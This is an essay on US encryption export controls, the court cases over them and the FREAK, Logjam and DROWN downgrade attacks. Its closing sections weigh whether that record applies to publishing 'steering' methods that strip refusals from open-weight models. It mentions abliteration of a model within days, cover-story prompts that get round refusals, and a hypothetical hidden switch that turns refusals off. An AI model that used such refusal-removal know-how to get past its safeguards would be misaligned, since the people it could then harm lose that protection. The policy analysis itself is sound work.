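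## How cryptography export controls worked and how enforcement failed

For about fifty years, Americans needed the government's permission to send strong encryption abroad. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. By the 1990s, free software could do this on an ordinary computer. The controls held back companies for a long time but did much less to stop individuals from publishing code. The courts never settled whether the government could stop people from publishing it.

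### What officials wanted

The main purpose of the export controls was to protect American eavesdropping on foreign communications. William Crowell, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), told a court in 1995 that the spread of cryptographic products would make it easier for foreign targets to keep information from the United States. In another case, a State Department official gave examples of such targets, including foreign armed forces, terrorists and drug smugglers.

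Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the policy. The resulting report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), identifies two purposes of the export controls. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, since senior intelligence officials accepted that a gradual loss of access to foreign communications was inevitable and were trying to gain time. The other was to watch and influence the industry, since a company that wanted a licence had to show the government what its product could do.

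In the 1970s academics and IBM brought cryptography into public view, and the NSA at first wanted legal limits on what researchers could publish. According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000), the agency hoped a committee would recommend such limits, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA for comment. The government then concentrated on using export law to control products.

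### Licences and exemptions

Under American export law, the State Department ran the Munitions List, which covered tanks and body armour, and the Commerce Department ran a list of dual-use goods. Encryption began on the Munitions List, and until 1983 every encryption export needed its own State Department licence.

The choice of list mattered. The State Department could take as long as it liked and refuse a licence on very general grounds. It could also ignore whether a foreign company already sold something equivalent, while the Commerce Department had to consider this by law and decide within 120 days. A munitions licence also had to name the customer. Diffie and Landau point out that this suited software badly, because manufacturers often sold through dealers and did not know who the final buyers were.

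These controls did not restrict the use or sale of encryption inside the United States, and anyone could import it. The government made exceptions for some exports, placing products that only checked a user's identity on the Commerce list, along with products of any strength designed solely for banking transactions. American companies could usually get a licence to use strong encryption in their own foreign offices.

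The most important exception dates from 1992, when the NSA, the Commerce Department and industry agreed to ease exports of mass-market software with keys of no more than 40 bits. This agreement gave rise to "export-grade" encryption. The software had to use one of two approved methods and prevent users from changing the encryption. The State Department checked a product by sending the company a key and test data to encrypt and send back. A program with no encryption still counted as a munition if it had a "socket" where users could plug in their own.

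### What a key limit meant

A key of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did this with a single $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, the time needed to try every key is

$$T = \frac{2^n}{830{,}000} \text{ seconds}$$

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
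|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | 15 days |
| 56 bits | $7.2 \times 10^{16}$ | 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ years |

On average, the right key turns up halfway through the search, and the student found it after eight days. The previous summer, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA had also taken eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. He decrypted a made-up order sent to the software company Netscape in its browser's "secure" mode, and remarked that many people had access to that much computing power.

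A 56-bit key was far safer against a student, but not necessarily against a government. A thousand of the MIT machines would have cost $83 million and tried every 56-bit key in under three years, and purpose-built equipment could presumably have done it faster. A billion of the MIT machines would need almost a million times the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key.

The National Research Council could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Diffie and Landau doubt that the limit pleased either side. A personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month, which is too short a time to protect a company's product plans. But the NSA's equipment had only a fraction of a second to determine whether a message was worth recording. If even a few percent of the world's traffic had used 40-bit encryption, sorting messages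 this quickly would have become much harder.

### From munition to notification

In November 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce list. The White House (1996) acknowledged the growing civilian use of encryption and its importance to American business, but said exports still had to be controlled. The staff who handled licences moved departments too, so people expected little real change.

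The new rules the Commerce Department issued on 30 December were stricter for encryption than for other software. The department's dual-use rules, the EAR, generally exempted publicly available software, but not encryption software. Posting encryption code on the internet counted as an export unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. Printed code was exempt, although the government reserved the right to restrict print that a computer could easily scan.

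The limit on key length then rose in stages. The government first set a two-year period in which companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain users' keys. It relaxed the rules for 56-bit products in September 1998, before the two years ended. By then, according to Diffie and Landau, customers around the world had come to expect 128 bits. Stronger encryption cost no more to build or run, so they saw no reason to accept less.

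In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed all five House committees that had to consider it. Before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would make similar changes itself, which let it decide the details. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on 14 January.

Under the new rule, companies could export encryption of any strength to private customers in most countries, usually after a single government review. They could also export "retail" products to foreign governments. Other products for government customers still needed a licence, and equipment for protecting large communications networks could not count as retail. These limits preserved some protection for the NSA, whose main targets were national communications systems. In October 2000 the government removed the distinction between government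 and private customers for the European Union and eight other countries.

For publicly available source code, the human-readable text of a program, the government stopped requiring permission. An author could post the code online and only had to notify the Bureau of Export Administration. In June 2002 the agency, by then renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002), clarified the notification requirement but kept it. Diffie and Landau thought that even this requirement might be unconstitutional. They also doubted its value, because the intelligence agencies it served were presumably already watching the web.

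### PGP and Philip Zimmermann

The best-known enforcement failure began in June 1991, when someone posted an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) to Usenet, an international network of discussion groups. PGP used much longer keys than the export rules allowed. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, had written it.

Federal prosecutors in California investigated Zimmermann for three years, according to *News Release* by his lawyer, Philip Dubois. On 11 January 1996 they announced that they would not prosecute him or anyone else over the posting. The IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reports that they declined to explain the decision and warned against interpreting it as a change in policy. Zimmermann had always denied putting the program on the internet himself, so it may have been hard to prove that he had exported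 anything.

Diffie and Landau suggest another reason. MIT Press had published PGP's entire source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. Anyone abroad could buy the book, scan it and have a working program. The government did not challenge the publication, so a prosecutor would have had to explain to a jury why posting PGP was a crime when publishing it as a book was not. This explanation is plausible, but no official has confirmed it.

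The investigation was a burden for Zimmermann, and it probably discouraged other people. But it could not contain PGP, because it began after the program was public, and a conviction would not have removed any copies.

### The book and the disk

To test how the government treated books, the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department in February 1994 whether he could export Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that prints the source code of several strong encryption methods. The department said the book was outside its control, but when Karn asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, it classified the disk as a munition. He appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and sued.

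In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected all of Karn's claims. Judge Charles Richey held that the law barred courts from reviewing the State Department's decision to treat an item as a munition, though he could still consider Karn's constitutional arguments. He assumed without deciding that the First Amendment covered source code, but found that the government was regulating the source code disk for what it could help people do, not for the ideas on it. He therefore applied a fairly lenient test, which the rule passed.

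Karn had pointed out that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy and refused to examine that policy. He also found it rational to treat the disk differently, because Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort. That extra effort is a fair reason for a control meant to slow people down, but a weaker one for a control meant to keep the code from them.

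After encryption moved to the Commerce list, the federal appeals court in Washington sent the case back in 1997 for reconsideration under the new rules, without deciding whether Richey was right. The Commerce Department also refused to let Karn export the disk. When the 2000 rules made such code freely exportable, Karn agreed to let the court dismiss the case as moot. In *The Applied Cryptography Case* (Karn, 2000), he wrote that this was less satisfying than winning, but he had got what he wanted "for all practical purposes".

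### Bernstein's victory and its withdrawal

Daniel Bernstein came closer to overturning the controls. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he noticed that the rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, mathematical tools with many other uses, such as checking data for errors. He thought this was absurd because it was easy to turn a hash function into an encryption system. To prove it, he wrote Snuffle, which did so in less than four printed pages. The program left out the hash function itself, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

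When Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, it told him he needed a licence for the source code, a set of instructions in English, and his academic paper. It said the paper was exempt only after he sued. A federal district court ruled for him three times, holding in April 1996 that source code was protected speech, in December that the munitions rules were unconstitutional, and in August 1997 that the Commerce rules were too. The judge ordered the government not to enforce the rules against him, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that she suspended the order two weeks later, pending an appeal.

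In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the last of these rulings by two votes to one. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) held that the rules were a "prior restraint", meaning that people had to get official permission before they could speak. The Constitution allows prior restraints only in narrow circumstances, and the majority found three faults with the rules. They applied directly to scientific expression. They let officials refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, a standard that hardly limited officials' discretion. They also had inadequate safeguards, since officials could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants could not ask a court to review a refusal.

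The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow. It did not hold that all software was speech, and it expressed no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form that a computer runs. A licensing scheme with clear criteria, short deadlines and judicial review might therefore have survived. But the majority also said that attempts to stop the flow of scientific ideas, as opposed to products, would appear to strike at the core of the First Amendment.

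The other two opinions show how close the question was. Judge Myron Bright joined the majority but saw merit in the view that source code also controls computers and to that extent deserves no protection. He suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, reasoning that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it rather than discuss it. He thought Bernstein could argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, but could not have them struck down altogether.

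The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, so it has no force as precedent. The rehearing never took place. The government issued the 2000 rules, and the case went back to the district court. In October 2002 the government said there that it would not enforce several parts of the remaining regulations, according to a press release from Bernstein that McCullagh (2002) circulated in *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed*. A year later the judge dismissed the case and told Bernstein to return if the government made a "concrete threat" against him.

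### What the Junger ruling decided

The appeals ruling that survived came from a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were subject to export controls. It also said that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but might need a licence to export the same chapter in electronic form. A district court first ruled against him because it considered source code too functional to count as protected speech.

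In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. A court still considers what the code can do when it weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the restriction would reduce it directly and materially.

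The court did not decide whether the export controls passed that test. It noted that national security can outweigh free speech, but found the evidence inconclusive. Because the rules had just changed, it sent the case back to the district court, which first had to consider whether Junger could still challenge them. Junger later observed on LinuxSecurity that his had become the leading case on code as speech, although he had lost in the district court and Bernstein had won in two courts.

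No appeals court in these three cases left standing a ruling that the controls were unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service (2001) noted that courts had ruled both ways, generally depending on whether they saw encryption as expression or as a device. The government twice moved or loosened its rules while cases were pending, which made it harder to get a final answer. How far source code's protection extends to AI tools under current law is a separate question.

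### Foreign products

The controls could work only if foreigners had no good alternative to American products. By March 1996, a list kept by the company Trusted Information Systems included 1,181 encryption products worldwide. Critics often cited the list as proof that the controls had failed.

The National Research Council was less impressed. The company had obtained working copies of fewer than a tenth of the about 800 products on an earlier version of its list, and knew the rest from brochures. The council's committee read some of the foreign brochures and manuals and found serious weaknesses. One British product accepted a one-character key, and an Israeli one let users set the minimum length to zero. But the committee had no reason to think specialised American security products were better on average. An amateur reviewer had broken into files protected by four of eight popular American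 programs in less than two hours.

Companies could also get around the controls legally. An American company could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which would add the encryption and resell it. It could also help foreign engineers build a product from public knowledge. A foreign company could buy an American one along with its products, and the government generally made no attempt to recover the products. RSA Data Security, whose encryption methods the 40-bit agreement had approved, announced a partnership with the Chinese government to fund new encryption software written by Chinese scientists.

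### What the controls delayed

Even so, the National Research Council concluded that the controls had significantly slowed the use of encryption around the world. Most people and companies did not want a separate encryption program, so they used whatever came with their word processor, browser or email, and American companies dominated that market. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and a study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. Free programs on the internet were a poor option for companies that wanted technical support and a supplier they could trust.

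It is hard to say how much of the delay the controls caused. Encryption was not widely used even in the United States, where it was legal, so a lack of interest in security must explain part of the delay. But the controls had some effect there too, because companies often preferred to sell one weak version everywhere. The council thought both causes probably played a part. It also said plainly that the controls could not stop major powers, which built their own encryption, some of it practically unbreakable, or hostile states, which were unlikely to worry about pirating American software.

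The council's judgement carries weight because 13 of the 16 experts on its committee had security clearances and they still recommended looser controls. Diffie and Landau reach a similar verdict on the past, although they also favoured wider use of encryption and Diffie had supported Bernstein in court. In their account, the NSA's aim was to delay ordinary commercial encryption, and the policy achieved this for forty of its fifty years.

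Fear of punishment was probably part of the reason. Exporters risked civil and criminal penalties, and foreign buyers who broke a licence's terms could lose access to all American exports. Prosecutors used export law against sellers of physical goods, including a company that exported laser mirrors without a licence. Zimmermann, Karn, Bernstein and Junger were never punished, but Bernstein gave the court a statement from another programmer whom the government had found in violation for posting encryption online. Junger said he had held back some of his work for fear of breaking the rules. Companies also had reason to be careful because the same officials would have to approve their next product. Some told the National Research Council that this discouraged them from criticising the process in public.

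These pressures worked best on businesses that made finished products and had foreign sales to lose. But in the 1990s, more software came from loose groups of volunteers in many countries who shared their source code. Diffie and Landau report that few of the people who posted encryption code complied with the licensing rules. Even if an American group obeyed the rules by releasing an operating system without encryption, programmers abroad could add it themselves.

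## What the encryption controls did to security

The limits on key length applied only to exports, but they put weak encryption into software that Americans used too. Much of that encryption was still in the software fifteen years after the government relaxed the rules, and researchers found that it exposed millions of web servers to eavesdropping.

### How weak encryption stayed in use

Netscape's browser protected credit card payments with a protocol called SSL, and the export rules led the company to make two editions. The American edition typically used 1,024-bit RSA keys to set up a connection and 128-bit keys to encrypt the traffic, while the international one used 512-bit and 40-bit keys. RSA keys need to be longer than the keys that encrypt traffic because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number, which is much faster than trying every key. Downloading the American edition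 was enough trouble that most people, even in the United States, apparently ended up with the weaker one.

American online shops wanted customers with either edition, so their servers had to support both strengths. SSL's designers therefore built in export-grade modes, which survived into early versions of TLS, the successor that now protects web addresses beginning with "https". These modes weakened the encryption of traffic and two methods of agreeing on a key, RSA and Diffie-Hellman.

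After 2000 hardly anyone needed these modes. The next version of TLS dropped them, and the main browsers stopped requesting them. But the shared libraries that other programs use for encryption kept them, and many servers would still use them on request. CIO's *New TLS decryption attack affects one in three servers* reports that security professionals didn't regard support for SSLv2, an early version of SSL, as a threat, because no modern browser would use it.

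### How a downgrade attack works

In a downgrade attack, an attacker forces two computers to use weak encryption even though both support strong encryption. The attacker has to control part of the network between them, such as the wireless router in a café.

1. The browser sends the server a list of the strong methods it supports.
2. The attacker intercepts the list and sends the server another, which contains only an export-grade method.
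3. The server replies as it would to a browser from the 1990s, with a weak key and a signature that proves the key is genuine.
4. The attacker relabels the reply, so that the browser receives a weak key under the name of a strong method.
5. The browser uses the weak key to set up the connection. The attacker breaks the key and can then read or alter everything that follows.

SSL and TLS include a check against such tampering. Before either computer should send private data, each sends a code calculated from all the messages it has sent and received, and the codes won't match if someone has changed a message. But an attacker who has already broken the weak key can forge the codes, so the check works only if breaking the key takes longer than the browser's time limit for the connection.

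### FREAK, Logjam and DROWN

Researchers announced the FREAK attack on 3 March 2015. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), who tracked its impact, credit Karthikeyan Bhargavan of the French institute INRIA and his team with discovering it. The attack relied on weak, export-grade RSA keys. Browsers that had asked for ordinary RSA should have rejected these keys, but bugs in several libraries made Safari, Internet Explorer, some versions of Chrome and other browsers accept them. The researchers broke such keys within hours on rented computers. Many servers kept using the same weak key for days, so an attacker could break it in advance.

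The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *Attack of the week* (2015) that the affected sites included whitehouse.gov, the FBI's tip page and the NSA's website.

Logjam, also from 2015, did the same with export-grade Diffie-Hellman keys. It exploited a flaw in the design of TLS, not a bug in the browser. The server signed its weak key but not the name of the method it had chosen, so the browser could not detect that the method had been mislabeled. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues explain in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2019) why these keys were so easy to break. Each key exchange relies on a large prime number, and 92% of the vulnerable sites among the million most popular domains used one of the same two primes. After a week of computation on each prime, the researchers could break a single connection in about 70 seconds. Browsers don't normally wait that long, but the researchers found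 ways to keep connections open.

A week's work on one prime took about 89,000 processor-core hours. Spread over 10,000 broken connections, that is only nine core-hours each.

DROWN followed in March 2016. Unlike the other two attacks, it works even when the victim's browser uses strong, up-to-date encryption throughout. In *DROWN*, Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016) recorded such connections and used the server's support for SSLv2 to decrypt one of them. They probed the server with altered copies of a recorded message, and each reply revealed a little about the original. To read a reply, they had to find a 40-bit export key. An attacker needed about 1,000 recorded connections and 40,000 probes to decrypt one connection. The computing took under eight hours and cost $440.

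By then, a $400 graphics card could test 515 million keys a second, enough to try every 40-bit key in about 36 minutes, compared with 15 days for the MIT student's machine in 1996.

The table compares the three attacks. Browser-trusted servers are those with a certificate that browsers accept as proof of identity.

| | FREAK | Logjam | DROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-era feature | 512-bit RSA keys | 512-bit Diffie-Hellman keys | 40-bit keys in SSLv2 |
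| Browser-trusted servers affected | 36.7% | 3.4% | 22% |
| Affected sites among the top million domains | 9.6% | 8.4% | 25% |
| Main repair | Browser makers fixed the bugs and servers dropped export keys | Browsers began rejecting short keys | OpenSSL blocked the vulnerable settings |

DROWN affected 33% of all HTTPS servers. Only 17% of HTTPS servers accepted SSLv2 themselves. The rest of the affected servers shared a key with another machine that did, often a mail server.

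The repairs went at very different speeds. Within about a week of FREAK's announcement, the affected share of browser-trusted servers fell from 36.7% to 6.5%. Green had found that most of the affected servers belonged to content delivery networks, companies such as Akamai that host copies of other people's websites, so a few firms could fix many servers at once. Among the top million domains, the share fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%. DROWN took longer to fix, and an estimated 1.2% of HTTPS servers were still vulnerable in 2019.

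### Server-Gated Cryptography

The export exception for banking led software companies to develop Server-Gated Cryptography (SGC), which Netscape called International Step-Up. Netscape and Microsoft shipped export browsers with strong encryption built in but switched off, according to the University of Cambridge's *Server Gated Cryptography*. Microsoft's *Server-Gated Cryptography* describes a similar arrangement for banks that ran export versions of its web server.

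A bank switched on the strong encryption by buying a special certificate. According to the manual for mod_ssl, an add-on for the Apache web server, the browser first connected with export-grade encryption and the server sent its certificate. If it was one of the special certificates, the browser started the negotiation again with strong encryption. In Netscape's version, as NetIQ's *Using Step-Up Cryptography* explains, the second negotiation took place inside the weakly encrypted session set up by the first.

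*Understanding Server Gated Cryptography* adds that the companies issuing these certificates had to sign contracts promising to supply only authorised users. Part of American export policy therefore depended on these companies checking whether a customer was a bank. In 1999 the list of eligible customers grew to include online merchants, insurers and health-care organisations.

SGC lost its purpose in 2000, when software companies could ship strong browsers everywhere, but VeriSign was still advertising it in 2009. Kinamo's *Should I buy an SGC SSL certificate?* (January 2016) reported that some sellers charged up to 50% more for an SGC certificate than for an ordinary one. By then SGC helped only people with very old browsers, who would have been safer upgrading.

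It also complicated the repair of newer software. When the makers of OpenSSL, one of the most widely used encryption libraries, fixed the FREAK bug in 2015, they still let a browser restart the negotiation in an irregular way, because SGC required it. The researchers who noticed this described no attack that used it, but programmers had to maintain and test one more exception for a rule that had ended fifteen years earlier.

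### Whether to blame the rules or old code

These attacks required both the export rules and a later failure to remove the export modes, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the blame. For Logjam, however, there is an unusually clear estimate of how many sites would have been exposed if the export modes had never existed. Adrian and colleagues calculated that an attacker who could break any 512-bit Diffie-Hellman key could compromise 45,100 of the most popular sites by downgrading connections. Only 118 of those sites used such short keys in ordinary connections, so almost all the exposure came from the export option.

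It is harder to judge how much the export rules contributed to DROWN, because SSLv2 had serious flaws of its own and reusing keys across machines had nothing to do with export law. But without 40-bit keys, the slower version of the attack would have taken far more computation, since a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find by trial. A bug in OpenSSL allowed a faster version, which took less than a minute on one processor and affected 26% of HTTPS servers. The rules probably contributed to this bug too, because it was in code that had to handle export-grade and full-strength keys side by side.

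The length of time is mostly the industry's fault. SSLv2's replacement arrived in 1996, but SSLv2 was not officially deprecated until 2011, according to CIO. Aviram and colleagues write that David Wagner and Bruce Schneier, two cryptographers who studied SSL in 1996, expected attacks on SSLv2 to become irrelevant once servers stopped accepting it. Twenty years later, about six million HTTPS servers still accepted it. In Dark Reading's *SSL Drowns In Yet Another Serious Security Flaw*, Schneier said the underlying problem was the demand for backwards compatibility.

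The export rules also did not require anyone to include weak modes in software for Americans. The encryption library wolfSSL never supported SSLv2 or export-grade encryption, so DROWN did not affect it. A library written after 2000 could easily leave out the old modes, but removing them from an older library risked breaking some users' connections. The content delivery networks responded quickly to FREAK, which suggests that they, at least, had left the old modes on through inattention.

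Aviram and colleagues found that an attacker could make OpenSSL use export ciphers even when the server operator had explicitly disabled them, so some careful operators were still exposed. They treat obsolete cryptography and deliberately weakened cryptography as separate sources of harm and blame both, which seems right. The weak modes existed mainly because of the government, but software makers and server operators were mainly responsible for most of the years the modes remained after 2000. Still, old software usually outlasts the requirements it was written to meet, so officials who require a weak product should expect some of it to remain after the requirement ends.

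### Whether anyone used the attacks

The researchers demonstrated all three attacks, but there is no good public evidence that criminals or governments used them widely. The DROWN team had no reason to believe that anyone had exploited the flaw before they announced it. More than a year later, *The SSL DROWN Attack* (2017), a post on a university course blog, reported that nobody had yet found a real case.

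This absence of evidence means more for DROWN than for FREAK or Logjam, because forty thousand SSLv2 connections would stand out in a server's logs if anyone looked. FREAK and Logjam happen mostly on the network between the victim and the server, so the server's operator might notice only what looked like an old browser. All three attacks also require an attacker to record or intercept the victim's traffic, and most criminals have easier ways to steal a password. Intelligence agencies would be better placed to use these attacks and less likely to be caught.

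The work required for repairs is better established. Apple, Google, Microsoft and others had to issue updates, and the operators of millions of servers had to change settings or install new software. People who used export browsers in the 1990s were also poorly protected even without a downgrade attack, though the demonstrations of 1995 and 1996 don't show how often anyone read their traffic.

### The claimed intelligence benefits

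Adrian and colleagues write that export-grade Diffie-Hellman keys were meant to be breakable only by the NSA. If the other limits had the same purpose, the NSA's advantage was brief. Doligez broke a 40-bit key three years after the 1992 agreement, and researchers first factored a 512-bit RSA key in 1999.

The export limits probably let the NSA read more foreign traffic, since it is unlikely to have defended them otherwise. But no public record shows how many messages it decrypted because of export-grade keys, or what it learned from them. Most members of the National Research Council's committee had security clearances, and the committee recommended looser controls. This suggests that the benefit was not overwhelming, although the committee may instead have expected the benefit to shrink.

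Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, are better evidence of the agency's abilities than of the controls' value. They describe a system for decrypting virtual private networks, which companies use to link their offices securely. Adrian and colleagues argue that the details fit an agency that had broken 1,024-bit Diffie-Hellman, which was ordinary strong encryption rather than export-grade, though they accept that the NSA might have used another method. They estimate that equipment to break one widely shared 1,024-bit prime a year would cost roughly $13 million, while America's codebreaking and related programmes had a budget of $10.5 billion in 2012. If they are right, the NSA could read a lot of traffic without weakened products, at least by the 2010s.

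The National Research Council and Diffie and Landau both accepted that the controls delayed foreign adoption of encryption, and this effect is better documented. But the delay also weakened security. If a foreign company sent its business plans unencrypted, the NSA could read them more easily, and so could a competitor or a thief.

### Weakened products and restricted knowledge

FREAK, Logjam and DROWN all exploited products that companies had deliberately weakened. The controls also restricted knowledge, as when the State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence for his paper and code. Only the restriction on knowledge resembles a limit on publishing a method, such as a steering technique. Withholding a paper deprives other people of what they would have learned or built from it, but it doesn't leave a weak key on anyone's server.

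Under Server Gated Cryptography (SGC), foreign users already had the strong encryption code in their browsers, but the rule stopped them from using it with most websites. This made them less secure without keeping the code from anyone.

The harm from restricted knowledge is much less well documented. Junger held back some of his work, but nobody has counted the papers researchers did not write or the flaws they would have found. The discovery of these attacks is some indirect evidence. Outside researchers found weaknesses that companies and governments had left in place for years, and the content delivery networks began removing export keys once FREAK was public. A licensing rule that delayed such research would probably have delayed the repairs too.

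This supports publishing after some preparation more than publishing immediately. The DROWN team warned the makers of affected software before announcing the attack. OpenSSL (2016) reports that its developers worked with the researchers for several weeks, and OpenSSL released the repaired version on the day the researchers announced the attack.

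## Whether the cryptography record applies to steering methods

Opponents of AI controls often cite the encryption controls as a precedent. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, says that the encryption controls failed because knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and that open-weight models raise the same problem. CEPA, a think tank, notes that the Center for Data Innovation cites the encryption controls as a warning against restricting open-source AI.

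Restrictions on cryptography failed only in part. Officials had little success against individuals who posted code, but for decades they held back companies that sold finished products. How this record applies to a restriction on steering methods therefore depends on which of these cases the restriction would resemble.

### Short code and published mathematics

Bernstein's encryption program and the core of a steering toolkit are both short enough to recreate from a description, so a rule against posting the code would stop few competent programmers from having it. This similarity favours free publication, at least for papers.

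The cryptography record is a weaker argument against restricting finished tools. Most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, even though free encryption programs were available, and most people who want a model without refusals will likewise choose something ready-made. The comparison therefore gives some support to the downstream view, and some to a narrow restriction on software that turns a formula into something an ordinary user can run.

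People can express both cryptography and steering methods as mathematics, so a rule on either has to separate ideas from products. The State Department allowed a book and forbade a disk containing the same code. A rule on steering would need a similar distinction, but research papers now often come with code that runs as soon as someone downloads it. This also favours free publication, since any rule that protects papers will exempt a good deal of working software.

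### Foreign authors and honest users

American companies dominated the software market of the 1990s, so export controls on American products covered much of the software that foreigners used. American officials have no comparable control over steering methods. Some of the most capable open models are Chinese, and researchers in India and Saudi Arabia have published research on refusal in language models. An American licensing rule for steering papers would therefore probably delay the spread of these methods less than the encryption rules delayed the spread of encryption, which is a reason to favour free publication. However, American companies own Hugging Face and GitHub, where people find many of the tools and modified models. American rules could restrict access to these more easily than access to papers, which gives the downstream view some support.

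The encryption controls also never restricted use inside the United States. A fraudster using a model stripped of its safeguards may live in the same country as the victims, and Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that export controls on open models would do little about domestic misuse. Only a domestic restriction could address this problem, and the encryption record contains no test of one, so it is weak evidence for or against such a restriction.

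Honest users of encryption vastly outnumber criminals, and the same is probably true of general steering libraries, though nobody has counted. It is less clear for Heretic. But the amount of harm each criminal can do also matters. As an illustration, if 100,000 people use a tool and 100 of them each do $5,000 of harm, the other users need to gain only about $5 each to offset it. If one of the 100 does $1 billion of harm, they need to gain about $10,000 each. This similarity to encryption therefore favours free publication while the worst plausible misuse stays small, but much less so once open models can help cause a catastrophe.

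### Who is less safe under a restriction

Encryption protects the person who uses it, so when officials limited key lengths, shoppers with export browsers became easier to rob. A model's refusals mostly protect other people from the user, and someone who cannot get a steering toolkit is usually no more exposed to crime as a result. Restricting toolkits would directly harm some users, such as a clinic that wants to confine its chatbot to health questions, but most of the harm would be indirect, because people would build fewer defences and find fewer flaws.

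I think this is the largest gap in the analogy.

 It removes the strongest argument against the encryption controls, that they directly harmed innocent people, and so it helps the restriction view.

The downgrade attacks don't apply to steering methods either, because a limit on publishing would not require anyone to ship a weakened product. The nearest equivalent is a library that blocks negative steering strengths, and nobody's security would depend on that. The comparison would hold if a rule required changes to the models themselves. For example, if a developer built a hidden switch into a public model so that approved researchers could turn off its refusals, much as banks could unlock strong encryption in export browsers, attackers would look for it.

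### The model as a second ingredient

PGP worked on its own, but a steering toolkit does nothing without a model. In this respect it is closer to Bernstein's program, which needed a hash function to encrypt anything. Hash functions were small and freely available, though, while only a well-funded organisation can train a model like GLM-5.3. Officials can therefore intervene before a developer releases the weights, a point of control they never had with encryption.

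Model weights are harder to control after release. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges, because anyone can copy them instantly, and concludes that governance should shift to hardware. It also proposes making commercial distributors of open-weight models legally responsible for foreseeable harms. Both proposals fit the view that controls belong downstream of steering toolkits, especially for models that need a data centre. A small model that is already on thousands of laptops is as easy to get as the steering method itself.

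### What a delay would achieve

Each month of delay let the NSA read another month of messages. A single delay in publishing a steering method achieves less, because it prevents harm only in the earliest months, when the models are weakest. If Arditi and colleagues had held back their 2024 finding for a year, the delay would have ended in June 2025, about 14 months before GLM-5.3 launched. It would probably also have delayed defences such as ReFAT.

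A delay that recurred with every new model would help more. AISI put open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber capability, and Abliteration.ai seems to have needed about three days to strip GLM-5.3 of its refusals. If the lack of ready-made tools stretched those three days to a month, a misuser who waited for a stripped model would be roughly five to eight months behind the frontier. Defenders could use the extra weeks to repair systems. But the misuser could meanwhile try giving the original model a cover story, a tactic that often worked in Anthropic's tests. This slightly favours restriction, mainly of software that can handle the newest and largest models.

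The value of a head start depends on what defenders can do with it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, compare AI research with the disclosure of software flaws. A software company can often write a repair within weeks and send it to users automatically, so publishing a flaw tends to help defenders once the company has had some warning. They caution AI researchers against assuming the same is true of their field, where they suspect openness brings smaller security benefits. Open-weight models support this caution, because no developer can repair a copy that someone has already downloaded. But the reasoning about software still applies when a model is used to attack a browser, because a repaired browser resists the attack no matter which model wrote the attack.

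Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common argument that publishing is acceptable because the work adds little to the existing literature or because someone else would soon publish it anyway. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a fair challenge to Bosco and Srinivasan, who defended their paper partly by arguing that similar methods already existed. But the challenge is stronger in a field that can act together, which would be harder in steering research because it includes hobbyists and students in many countries.

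### The controls on intrusion software

Governments have also tried to control software other than encryption. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export controls, added items related to "intrusion software" to its dual-use list. Intrusion software gets past a computer's defences, for example to steal data. The new entries covered the systems that generate, deliver and direct such software, and the technology for developing it. In export law "technology" includes know-how, so this last entry came close to controlling a method.

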